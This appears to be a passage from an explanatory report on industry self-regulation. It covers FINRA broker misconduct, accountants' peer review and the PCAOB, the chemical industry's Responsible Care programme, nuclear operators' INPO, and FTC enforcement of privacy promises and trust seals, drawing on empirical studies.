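The best evidence on ordinary misconduct covers the whole industry rather than a single case like Madoff's. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019), in *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, used FINRA's public records on brokers to build a database of 1.2 million people and follow American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015. Their definition of misconduct was wider than fraud and included, for example, customer complaints that led to a payment and penalties imposed by a regulator.

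Seven per cent of advisers had such a record, and at some of the largest firms more than 15 per cent did. About a third of those with records were repeat offenders. In an earlier version, Egan and colleagues (2016) calculated that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct.

About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but other firms undid much of this punishment by hiring them. PLANADVISER's *Many Advisers With Misconduct Records Are Reemployed* reports that 44 per cent found a new job in the industry within a year. Some firms seemed to specialise in misconduct and served customers who knew little about finance. This is a variant of Akerlof's lemons problem in which information about quality was free and public, but the customers who most needed it didn't know it existed.

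The study shows that FINRA leaves many repeat offenders at work even though it has the power to bar them. It also weakens Greenspan's claim about reputation, since firms with bad records survived for years beside firms with clean ones. But it doesn't show that FINRA is useless. Without compulsory registration there would have been no national record to study, and nobody knows how much misconduct there would be if brokers joined voluntarily.

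### Accountants review each other

An auditor checks a company's accounts on behalf of investors, but the company pays for the audit. In the 1970s a series of audit failures led congressional committees to consider regulating the profession. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants responded in 1977 with a private peer review scheme for firms that audited listed companies. Every three years another accounting firm examined each member firm's quality controls and a sample of its audits, then issued a clean, modified or adverse opinion. A Public Oversight Board of prominent outsiders oversaw the scheme, but the profession funded the board, which had no power to punish anyone.

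*The Credibility of Self-Regulation* (Gilles Hilary and Clive Lennox, 2005) found that audit firms gained clients after a clean peer review opinion and lost clients after a modified or adverse one. Critics had called peer review mutual back-scratching, but companies choosing an auditor would have ignored the opinions if they were worthless. This is some of the best evidence for unsupervised self-regulation, because it shows that accountants sometimes publicly criticised their competitors and that clients acted on the criticism.

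However, the peer review opinions could only help clients choose among smaller audit firms, because none of the giant firms, which audited most large companies, ever failed a review. A company's managers may also choose an auditor to gain a good reputation with investors, but a dishonest manager might prefer a lax auditor.

The scheme was visibly in trouble before Enron. At the SEC's insistence, an outside lawyer checked whether staff at PricewaterhouseCoopers were obeying the rules against investing in companies the firm audited. In January 2000 he reported 8,064 violations, and nearly half of the partners had admitted at least one. The SEC then asked the Public Oversight Board, a private watchdog funded by the accountants' institute, to check the other large firms. That May the institute, whose most powerful members were the firms to be checked, told the board that it would not pay for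 the work.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. About a month later its auditor, Arthur Andersen, announced that it had passed its latest peer review, by its competitor Deloitte. Reviewers looked at a sample of audits and could easily miss a bad one. Deloitte may have been right that Andersen was no worse than its rivals, as evidence from Dyck, Morse and Zingales suggests. But a clean peer review was of little use to investors if every large firm could get one and still miss a fraud of this size.

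The Public Oversight Board voted to disband in January 2002, after the SEC's chairman discussed a replacement with the big firms without consulting the board. In July, after an even larger accounting fraud at the telephone company WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which ended peer review as the main check on auditors of listed companies.

### Public inspectors

The Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Any firm that audits a company listed in the United States must register with the board. The board's own staff inspect the largest firms every year and the others at least every three years. The board sets auditing standards and can fine auditors or bar them. The SEC appoints its members and approves its rules and budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, so accountants can't stop an investigation by refusing to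 pay.

| System | Membership | Inspector | What a public agency can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Stock Exchange before 1934 | Voluntary | The Exchange | Nothing |
| New York Stock Exchange, 1934 to 1975 | Voluntary | The Exchange | Some rules, but not penalties |
| FINRA | Compulsory | FINRA | Rules; penalties that are too harsh |
| Accountants' peer review | Voluntary in law | A rival firm | Nothing directly |
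| PCAOB | Compulsory | The PCAOB | Rules, budget, and penalties that are too harsh or too lenient |

The effect of public inspection is hard to measure because almost everything about American auditing changed in 2002. Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) gets around this by comparing auditors outside the United States who worked under the same American rules but faced different risks of inspection. Many foreign companies list their shares in the United States and use auditors in their home countries. Some governments let the PCAOB's inspectors in, while others, including China's, kept them out for years.

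Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect were more likely than auditors it could not inspect to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating profits. The two groups had not differed in this way before inspections began, which makes national differences in auditing traditions a less likely explanation. The measures are indirect, since an auditor might issue more warnings out of excessive caution. But the results fit the argument of DeMarzo, Fishman and Hagerty that a public agency can improve conduct merely by being able to investigate.

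China gave inspectors full access in 2022. They examined eight audits by two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PwC in Hong Kong, and found serious deficiencies in seven. The sample is very small, and inspectors deliberately pick difficult audits. A deficiency means the auditor gathered too little evidence, but the accounts may still be right.

Public inspection was worse than peer review at showing investors which audit firms were good. Lennox and Jeffrey Pittman found in *Auditing the Auditors* (2010) that clients did not react to the PCAOB's reports as they had to peer reviewers' opinions. The PCAOB gives no overall grade. The law also makes it keep criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problem within a year, which gives firms a reason to improve.

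Inspectors can also be compromised. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of the audits that the PCAOB planned to inspect, with help from former PCAOB employees who had joined the firm and one current PCAOB employee. KPMG used the lists to revise its audit files before the inspections. The SEC fined it $50 million in 2019.

### Whom the regulators protect

Critics of these bodies also say that they shelter established firms. The clearest example is the minimum commission that the brokers agreed on in 1792, which lasted until 1 May 1975. The SEC, the public supervisor, had held power over commission rates since 1934 but tolerated this price-fixing for four decades before abolishing it. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against the Exchange for making members cut their private telephone and telegraph lines to a competing non-member without giving him a hearing.

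The legal scholar Adam Pritchard, writing in *Regulation* (2003), accepted that exchanges might act as cartels but argued that governments were no better placed to resist industry pressure. Exchanges earn money from trading, and fraud drives traders away, so exchanges have a reason to fight it. Officials mainly want to avoid scandals, and companies can lobby them too. Pritchard admitted that an exchange has little reason to stop executives from looting their own company, because that barely affects trading. His argument is therefore stronger for rules about trading than for rules against the kind of abuse that ruined shareholders in 2002.

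Registration is hardest on small firms. DeFond and Lennox reported in *The Effect of SOX on Small Auditor Exits and Audit Quality* (2011) that more than 600 small auditors stopped auditing listed companies after the 2002 Act. This reduced competition, but the auditors who left had tended to do poorer work than those who stayed, and their clients generally got better audits afterwards, so investors gained something from the exits. Small brokers have long complained that FINRA picks on firms too weak to fight back, as InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire* (2026) describes. Egan and colleagues found high rates of misconduct at some of the largest firms, which gives at least some reason to ask where FINRA directs its effort.

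In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the proposal. In January 2026 the SEC cut the PCAOB's budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362.1 million, saying that regulators must not burden businesses excessively (SEC 2026). The SEC also appointed a new PCAOB chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, who had spent forty years at the accounting firm EY (SEC 2026). His experience may help him understand audits, but his appointment is also what someone worried about regulatory capture would expect.

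The PCAOB is still inspecting firms and bringing cases. *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* (Cohn, 2026) reported better results at the six largest firms in August. The PCAOB reorganised its enforcement staff into five specialised units in November, according to *What PCAOB Division Reorganization Means For Enforcement* (Ceresney, June and Flinn, 2026). The SEC has been hiring for its own group to pursue auditors. The SEC's chief accountant complained that firms drag out PCAOB cases, which the law keeps secret until they end. *Reading Between the Lines* (National Law Review, 2026) suggests that the SEC may be taking over as the main enforcer.

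Logothetis also wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on each firm's system of quality control. Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections* that on 2 November the SEC approved changes to the rule this plan depends on. Focusing on these systems could catch a firm's bad habits before they affect many audits. But peer review also concentrated on quality-control systems, and Deloitte approved Andersen's just after Enron failed.

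## Chemical plants and nuclear reactors: private safety programmes

A bad audit misleads investors, but a chemical leak or a reactor meltdown can kill people who never did business with the company. If a Northlight battery factory exploded, its neighbours couldn't sue for fraud, because the company had told them nothing and taken no money from them. They could sue for damages, but the company couldn't pay if the accident were large enough. Without a special regulator, preventing such accidents would depend mostly on the industry's own rules.

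The American chemical and nuclear industries each set up a private safety programme after a disaster, but they enforced their programmes very differently. Public agencies also regulated both industries, so neither is a test of private rules alone.

### A promise to improve

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, cite polls in which favourable opinion of the American chemical industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. Only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another.

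Canadian chemical makers responded in 1985 with a programme called Responsible Care. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The association's roughly 180 members produced most of the industry's output. Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop report that chemical industries in 45 countries had versions of the programme by 2000.

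American members accepted ten principles and six codes, which covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, distribution, customers' use of products, and emergency planning with local residents. The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" but specified no amount. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

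Enforcement was weak. A member of the association's board described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. No outsider had to check it. The association said it would expel any member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had expelled nobody by the time King and Lenox published their study in 2000, partly because competition law limits how far rival companies can punish each other.

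Campaigners tested whether members were as open as they had promised. According to Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014) in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, the Public Interest Research Group telephoned 192 plants owned by members in 1992 and asked nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. Only about 19 answered all nine. The association introduced reviews by other chemical companies in 1996, but when the campaigners repeated the survey in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the required information.

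The programme might still have worked. Executives from leading companies put pressure on laggards at industry meetings, and members could teach each other cheaper ways to cut waste. But the programme might also have attracted polluters who wanted to look responsible, a problem called adverse selection.

### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox tested these possibilities with the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. They followed 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect for its size and industry.

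Members were dirtier than non-members on this measure when the programme began. The association had imposed the programme on its existing members, so this difference alone doesn't show that polluters joined to hide. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than those that stayed out, but so were companies that left.

Members also improved more slowly. Allowing for differences such as size, the average non-member's yearly rate of emission cuts rose by about 11 percentage points after the programme began, compared with about 2 points for the average member. King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps by drawing public attention to companies outside it.

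They were cautious about concluding that the programme did harm. When they compared each company's relative emissions only with its own record, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relied on the few companies that joined or left during the period. The firmer finding is that there was no evidence that members improved faster than non-members.

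The main difficulty is that companies chose whether to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this with instrumental variables, which are influences on a company's decision to join that should not directly affect pollution at the plant under study. Suppose New Jersey forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant there. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, because it already has to make some of the improvements. If Dow joins, the programme also covers its Louisiana plant, where New Jersey's rules don't apply. Researchers can use such outside pressures to separate the programme's effect from differences between the companies that join and those that don't.

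The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an estimated 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of progress.

This estimate depends heavily on the statistical adjustments. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee. It found no effect on average, and only some versions of the analysis showed an increase in air pollution, of 7 to 9 per cent. Before any adjustment, members' air pollution per employee had fallen by 11.8 per cent a year, against 2.6 per cent for non-members. These raw figures alone would make the programme look like a success, but members started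 out dirtier and so may have had more easy cuts available.

Responsible Care did seem to protect the industry's reputation. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after Bhopal, an accident at one chemical company harmed the others more than it would have before, and that this spillover shrank once the programme began. If the programme did not reduce members' pollution, it may have reassured outsiders more than it should have.

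### Did members have fewer accidents?

The evidence on accidents is more favourable. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) covers 2,963 plants owned by 1,867 companies over the same years. It counts accidents that killed at least one worker or put three or more in hospital.

Members' plants had more of these accidents, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12 at other plants, but members may also have run more dangerous plants. To allow for this, the researchers used a federal rule that made companies capture certain hazardous air pollutants. Joining cost less for companies that emitted a lot of these pollutants, because they had to cut pollution anyway. The equipment they installed to clean their exhaust gases should have had little effect on falls and explosions.

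| Estimate for members' plants | Accidents prevented per 100 plants a year | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental variable | 2.99 | 69% |
| Matching members' plants with similar plants outside | 0.66 | about 30% |

The larger estimate implies that, without Responsible Care, members' plants would have had 4.31 accidents a year per 100 plants, nearly four times the rate at non-members' plants, which is possible but hard to believe. The larger estimate was also only weakly significant in the version that Finger and Gamper-Rabindran presented in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, and they found no clear effect on fatal accidents alone. The smaller estimate is easier to accept, and would still mean that the programme saves about $180 million a year.

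Finger and Gamper-Rabindran explain the difference between accidents and pollution by how each affects the company. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, injures its workers and raises its insurance premiums. Managers can prevent some explosions by taking more care, and having to sign a safety report each year may prompt them to do so. Cutting emissions often requires expensive new equipment, and the law set no limits on several of the chemicals in the inventory. On this explanation, Responsible Care helped companies do what was already in their interest but could not make them spend money for other people's benefit.

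The safety benefit may not have lasted. In a 2014 draft, Li and colleagues used a similar method for 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction in accidents among members. Other companies may have caught up, or the programme may have helped mainly in the years just after Bhopal.

### Outside auditors arrive

The most obvious remedy was to have outsiders check compliance. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry answered King and Lenox's criticism by pointing out that it had replaced its old codes and added a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. The association approved outside certification for the whole programme in June 2002 and required it from 2005. Every member had to be certified by the end of 2007 and recertified every three years.

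Certification made no measurable difference to pollution or accidents:

- Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared emissions at members' and non-members' plants before and after the change. They studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010.
- Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, made a similar comparison of accidents at 1,136 plants over the same years.

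These studies can't rule out a small benefit, but they suggest that an outside auditor isn't enough to make a private code work. One likely reason is that the certifiers checked management practices, so a company could pass without reducing its emissions by any particular amount. Accountants' peer review had a similar weakness.

### Nuclear plants inspect one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the nuclear industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", as well as follow stricter public rules. That December the utilities that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

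The utilities had good reason to care about each other's plants, because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public and the government against all of them. Joseph Rees titled his book, the best-known study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*. The utilities also shared some of the financial risk, because Congress had already made every operator help pay for a major accident at any other's plant.

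The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It described how the system worked in 2010, when 26 utilities ran 104 reactors at 66 sites:

1. **Inspection.** Every two years about 20 people examined each site. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on long loan from the industry, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The work took five or six weeks, including two at the plant, and the team watched operators handle emergencies in a simulator.
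2. **Grading.** INPO gave each site a grade from 1, the best, to 5, which meant that it had to shut down.
3. **Peer pressure.** Each year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant received a 4 had to explain why on the spot.
4. **Follow-up.** Each plant wrote a plan to fix its problems. INPO watched weak plants more closely and sent help.

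INPO showed its assessments only to chief executives and site managers. When it shared lessons with other plants, it removed the site's name. Secrecy probably makes staff more willing to admit mistakes, but it also leaves people who live near a badly run reactor unaware of its grade.

Insurance gives utilities a financial reason to care about their INPO grades. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that utilities must belong to INPO to buy cover from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer (one owned by its customers), and that INPO's inspections affect their premiums. This is close to the arrangement that Shavell recommends in theory, in which the insurer can see whether a company takes precautions. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, wants AI developers to adopt something similar, but concedes that nuclear operators already had liability cover from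 another insurer when the Three Mile Island accident happened.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors and can close them. The NRC does its own inspections. INPO meets with it four times a year and reports serious problems at particular plants to it. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the agency as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

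### Peach Bottom

The Philadelphia Electric Company's Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania severely tested this system. According to TMIA's *Peach Bottom chronology*, compiled by an anti-nuclear campaign group, INPO concluded in December 1985 that the company's performance was still getting worse. The next month INPO's president, Zack Pate, took the matter to the chairman of the company's board, John Everett, writing that standards at the plant were "unacceptably low".

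The plant kept running for more than a year after that letter. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down because of misconduct by its operators and failures by the company's management. INPO then called Peach Bottom "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" in an unusually harsh report. The utility's president, John Austin, resigned on 3 February 1988 (TMIA, 2019).

Rees gives INPO a more active part in these events. According to Trout's summary of Rees's account, INPO forced out the utility's chief executive and chief operating officer by leaking damaging information to the NRC. INPO could therefore bring down a member company's leaders, which the chemical association had never tried to do.

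But Peach Bottom also shows the limits of private pressure. INPO had identified the plant's decline fifteen months before the shutdown, but a private warning to the chairman hadn't fixed it, and INPO lacked the NRC's power to close the plant.

### Who made reactors safer?

No American commercial reactor has melted down since 1979. INPO's grades suggest steady improvement. INPO last gave a 5, its lowest grade, in the late 1980s, and by 2010 between 80 and 90 per cent of sites had one of the top two grades. INPO's leaders told the oil spill inquiry that self-regulation had transformed safety, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

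This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because INPO awards the grades itself and meltdowns are so rare that a long period without one proves little. If each of 100 reactors had a 1 in 10,000 chance of melting down in any year, the country would average one meltdown a century, and 47 years without one would be more likely than not even if safety had never improved.

It is even harder to tell how much of any improvement INPO caused. Researchers could compare chemical companies inside and outside Responsible Care, but every nuclear utility joined INPO, so there is no comparison group. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and the public and regulatory reaction to the accident hurt the industry's profits and slowed the building of reactors. The utilities had also just seen how expensive an accident could be, and might have become more careful without INPO or the NRC.

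INPO and the NRC can also miss the same danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. Both bodies had been inspecting the plant. In a report reprinted in a U.S. Senate hearing record, Congress's audit office urged the NRC to respond more aggressively to the problems at Davis-Besse.

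### Why INPO had more power over its members

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 chemical companies | All 26 nuclear utilities (2010) |
| Shared fate | A common reputation | A common reputation, plus a duty to help pay for each other's major accidents |
| Inspection | Self-assessment, with some peer review from 1996 | Teams from INPO and other utilities every two years |
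| Sanctions | Embarrassment, and expulsion that the association never used | Grades revealed to rivals, higher premiums, loss of insurance, a report to the NRC |
| Public regulator | Separate agencies for pollution and worker safety, with no comparable link to the programme | One agency that INPO alerts and that can close a plant |

As the theory of free-riding predicts, a small chemical company had less reason to protect its industry's reputation than a nuclear utility did, since there were only 26 utilities. It could also leave its association and stay in business, whereas a utility that left INPO would lose its insurance. Rees also noted that public regulation limited competition between utilities, so those that spent money on safety had less reason to fear being undercut by careless rivals.

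Few industries share these features. The oil spill inquiry recommended that oil and gas companies set up a private safety body too, but World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* points out that the small number of nuclear sites and owners makes INPO hard to copy.

The inquiry also warned against using private policing as a substitute for government, and one of its examples came from the electricity industry. Power companies had resisted regulation of the toxic ash from burning coal and offered a voluntary plan instead, and the Environmental Protection Agency held back from issuing rules. In 2008 a Tennessee Valley Authority dam in eastern Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash. INPO's inspectors and the NRC oversaw the authority's nuclear reactors, but no comparable inspections or federal safety rules covered its ash.

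## Online privacy: published promises enforced as deception

In the late 1990s, American websites collected names, addresses and shopping habits from millions of people, and no general law limited how they could use this information. The FTC at first chose not to ask for such a law. It encouraged companies to publish privacy policies, and treated a company that broke its own policy as having deceived its customers. Companies wrote their own rules, as the chemical makers had, but now a public agency could act against those that broke them.

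### Counting the promises

In the FTC's 1998 report to Congress, Landesberg, Levin and colleagues called self-regulation the "preferred approach" to online privacy. As an example of what worried them, they cited a medical clinic's website that asked visitors to describe their medical problems and tick topics such as incontinence or prostate cancer, but didn't say who would see the answers.

That March, 40 FTC staff members searched more than 1,400 websites. The main sample of 674 sites represented American commercial sites as a whole. According to the FTC, 92 per cent of them collected personal information, only 14 per cent said anything about what they did with it, and about 2 per cent had a comprehensive privacy policy. Of 212 sites aimed at children, 89 per cent collected information from children and fewer than 10 per cent gave parents any control over it.

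The five commissioners unanimously asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one that year. The commissioners gave companies more time to address everyone else's data.

By 2000 most sites had something to say about privacy, so the staff started examining what they said. FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) judged sites against four fair information practices:

- **Notice:** telling people what the site collects and how it uses it
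- **Choice:** letting people refuse other uses, such as marketing or sale to another company
- **Access:** letting people see their data and correct or delete it
- **Security:** protecting the data from theft and misuse

The staff randomly sampled 335 sites with at least 39,000 visitors a month, and separately examined 91 of the 100 busiest sites. The table combines their results with those from the 1998 survey and from surveys that Mary Culnan, a Georgetown University professor, ran in 1999.

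| | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample: any privacy statement | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Busiest sites: any privacy statement | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Random sample: all four practices | Not measured | 10% | 20% |
| Busiest sites: all four practices | Not measured | 22% | 42% |

The jump from 14 to 66 per cent is partly due to a change of sample, because the 1998 figure covers commercial sites of every size and the later figures cover only sites with many visitors. But the busiest sites also improved, without any law requiring it.

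The 20 per cent figure came from generous marking. A site earned credit for access if visitors could update an email address, and for security if it made a single statement about security. The staff also checked what sites promised, not what they did, though they could directly observe whether other companies, mostly advertising networks, placed cookies on visitors' computers. Cookies are small files that can track a person from site to site. Other companies placed them at 57 per cent of the sites in the random sample, and only 22 per cent of those sites told their visitors.

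In May 2000 the commission voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring all four practices. The majority concluded that self-regulation alone would not bring the rest of the market up to the industry leaders' standards.

### The dissent

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the report "embarrassingly flawed". Swindle argued that no industry code has ever bound every firm, so no result could have met the majority's standard. The 1999 and 2000 surveys had also asked different questions. On the closest comparison available, the share of sites covering all four practices had risen in a year from 10 to 25 per cent in the random sample and from 22 to 57 per cent among the busiest sites.

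Swindle's strongest complaint was that the majority had not estimated the cost of the law it proposed. The new children's law had just taken effect, and one lawyer expected her clients to spend $60,000 to $100,000 a year to comply. Newspapers reported that some small companies had stopped serving children. A broader law might likewise protect big websites from small competitors.

The majority had instead stressed the cost of doing nothing, citing a forecast that privacy fears could cost online shops up to $18 billion by 2002. Swindle looked up the forecast and found that it assumed the industry would do nothing about privacy and the government would pass a law, which would make consumers even more nervous.

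Swindle wanted the FTC to enforce existing promises and let customers who disliked a site's policy go elsewhere. That works only if people can understand the policy, and the FTC's staff often couldn't. One company said it "does not sell or rent user information to anyone", then listed business partners and sponsors who might receive it. Another told customers to write in if they wanted emails, and in the next sentence told them to write in if they didn't.

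In *Statement of Commissioner Thomas B. Leary*, Leary took a position between the two sides. He supported a law but thought clear notice would usually be enough. He also warned that merely mentioning privacy on a website could make people think the site protected them. Swindle too would have accepted a law limited to notice, if there had to be one. Congress passed neither version, so the FTC continued to rely on its power to act against deception.

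### From a broken promise to a fine

Suppose Northlight's home battery comes with an app that records when a household uses electricity, and so when its members are likely to be out. A typical case would go like this:

1. **Promise.** Northlight's privacy policy says that it will not share these records.
2. **Practice.** It sells them to an advertising company.
3. **Mismatch.** A journalist or former employee reveals the sales, and the FTC investigates. It doesn't have to prove that Northlight meant to deceive anyone.
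4. **Consent order.** Northlight settles. It agrees not to misrepresent its practices again and usually accepts years of record-keeping or outside assessments.
5. **Fine.** If Northlight breaks the order, the FTC can ask a court to fine it for each violation.

In most cases the FTC can't fine a company for the original broken promise. The main exceptions are violations of specific rules, such as those on children's data. Facebook's 2012 settlement over its privacy promises included no fine, but in 2019 the company agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the resulting order.

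For decades the FTC also asked federal courts to make companies return money they had gained by deception. The Supreme Court ended this in 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, a case about a payday lender whom a lower court had ordered to pay about $1.27 billion. The justices unanimously held that the section of the FTC Act the agency had relied on allowed courts to stop illegal conduct, but not to order repayment. The FTC can still recover money by a slower and often harder route. It must first win a case before the agency itself, which it can do without evidence of bad faith, and then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

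If Northlight earns $1 million a year from the records and the FTC takes three years to stop it, the company may keep all $3 million. Northlight would still risk bad publicity, action by state officials and private lawsuits, as well as much larger fines if it did the same thing again.

### Promising less

A company can avoid a deception charge more easily by promising less. If Northlight's policy says that it "may share information with selected partners", selling the records breaks no promise. In 2000 the FTC acknowledged that it generally lacked authority to require companies to adopt a privacy policy. In 2004 California began requiring commercial sites that collect Californians' personal information to post one, but a company could comply with a policy that allowed almost anything.

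The FTC's staff had already found cautious wording in privacy policies in 2000. One company said only that it would "do our best" to honour requests not to share data. Many reserved the right to change their policies and told customers to keep checking. Companies had good reasons for some of this vagueness, since they couldn't foresee every use of their data. But under this system, a company that breaks a firm promise even once is in more legal danger than a competitor that never made one.

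In *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued that the FTC had moved over time from enforcing companies' explicit promises to protecting what consumers would reasonably expect. They also argued that its settlements had come to function much like case law. Few cases reached a judge, but privacy lawyers studied each complaint and order to work out what the agency would tolerate, and advised their clients accordingly.

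In 2009, the FTC brought a case against the retailer Sears, which had paid customers $10 to install software that tracked nearly everything they did online. Sears disclosed this only deep in a long licence agreement. The FTC treated the disclosure as inadequate and the offer as deceptive, so accurate small print doesn't always protect a company.

Solove and Hartzog also pointed out that the FTC can act against unfair practices even when a company has promised nothing. The FTC used this power, which requires proof of substantial injury, against the maker of the dangerous tractors. It also brought a case against the Wyndham hotel group, whose computers hackers had broken into three times, and in 2015 a federal appeals court confirmed in that case that weak data security could be unfair.

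Three years later another appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because it told the company to have reasonable security without saying what that meant. Norms that develop through settlements can be influential and still fail when a company challenges them in court. Substantial injury is also hard to prove when several million people each lose a little privacy, a situation where Shavell expected private lawsuits to fail too.

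### The seal and what it certified

Websites could also buy a seal from a private body that reviewed their privacy practices. The best-known issuer, TRUSTe, was paid by the companies it certified, as auditors are. The FTC's 2000 survey found seals on 8 per cent of randomly sampled sites and 45 per cent of the busiest sites.

In the random sample, 52 per cent of the sites with seals had policies that covered all four fair information practices, which implies about 17 per cent for sites without seals. This comparison covers only written policies, and a company could write a good policy while treating its visitors badly.

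Edelman's *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* compares the conduct of websites with and without trust seals, using data from SiteAdvisor, a service that tested sites for problems such as spam and harmful downloads. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* reports that, among more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4 per cent of those with TRUSTe's seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of those without it. The difference remained after allowing for a site's popularity and, roughly, its type. Sites with BBBOnline, a rival seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did better than those with TRUSTe's.

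This is the adverse selection one would expect when a seal is easy to get. The evidence has limits, though. Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, and only slightly more than 5 per cent of the sites that TRUSTe certified were untrustworthy even on this measure. SiteAdvisor's tests also covered more than privacy, which was all that TRUSTe claimed to certify, although visitors who saw the seal probably did not know that.

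TRUSTe (2006) replied that it turned down 12 per cent of applicants and required every successful applicant to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's findings, because a dishonest company can make the changes and pass.

TRUSTe told the public that it reviewed every certified company each year, but in November 2014 the FTC alleged that it had skipped more than 1,000 of these reviews between 2006 and January 2013. TRUSTe responded that this was less than 10 per cent of the total, according to the law firm Winston & Strawn. The FTC (2015) also accused TRUSTe of misrepresenting itself as a non-profit organisation.

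TRUSTe paid $200,000, at most $200 for each review it had skipped. Consumer groups called this too little to deter anyone, according to MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC*. The FTC answered that the sum was a significant part of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. Inside Privacy notes that the order had no consequences for the certified companies. Deception law held a private certifier to its promises, which no public authority had been able to do with the Better Business Bureaus in the 1920s, but only after TRUSTe had skipped reviews for about seven years.

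### Privacy law in late 2026

The United States still has no general federal privacy statute. States have passed their own laws instead, starting with California in 2018. CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, counts 23 states with comprehensive privacy laws, including Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont, which passed theirs this year. The Louisiana and Oklahoma laws take effect on 1 January 2027, Alabama's in May 2027 and Vermont's in January 2028.

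U.S. state consumer privacy laws give people rights that don't depend on what a company has promised. Solove (2026) explains in *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws* that nearly all of these laws let people see and delete their data, and most let people refuse its sale and require companies to get consent before using sensitive data. Otherwise the laws rely mainly on notice and choice, so companies still largely decide what to collect. Maryland's law is an exception because it strictly limits collection.

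Enforcement is usually up to the state's attorney general, and individuals can rarely sue. Many states also give a company 30 to 60 days to fix a violation before penalising it, so a first offence may again bring no penalty. How actively a state enforces its law may matter more than how the law is worded. Null (2026), in *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*, calls Texas's law relatively weak but ranks the state among the country's leading privacy enforcers, because its attorney general has a large budget and uses it.

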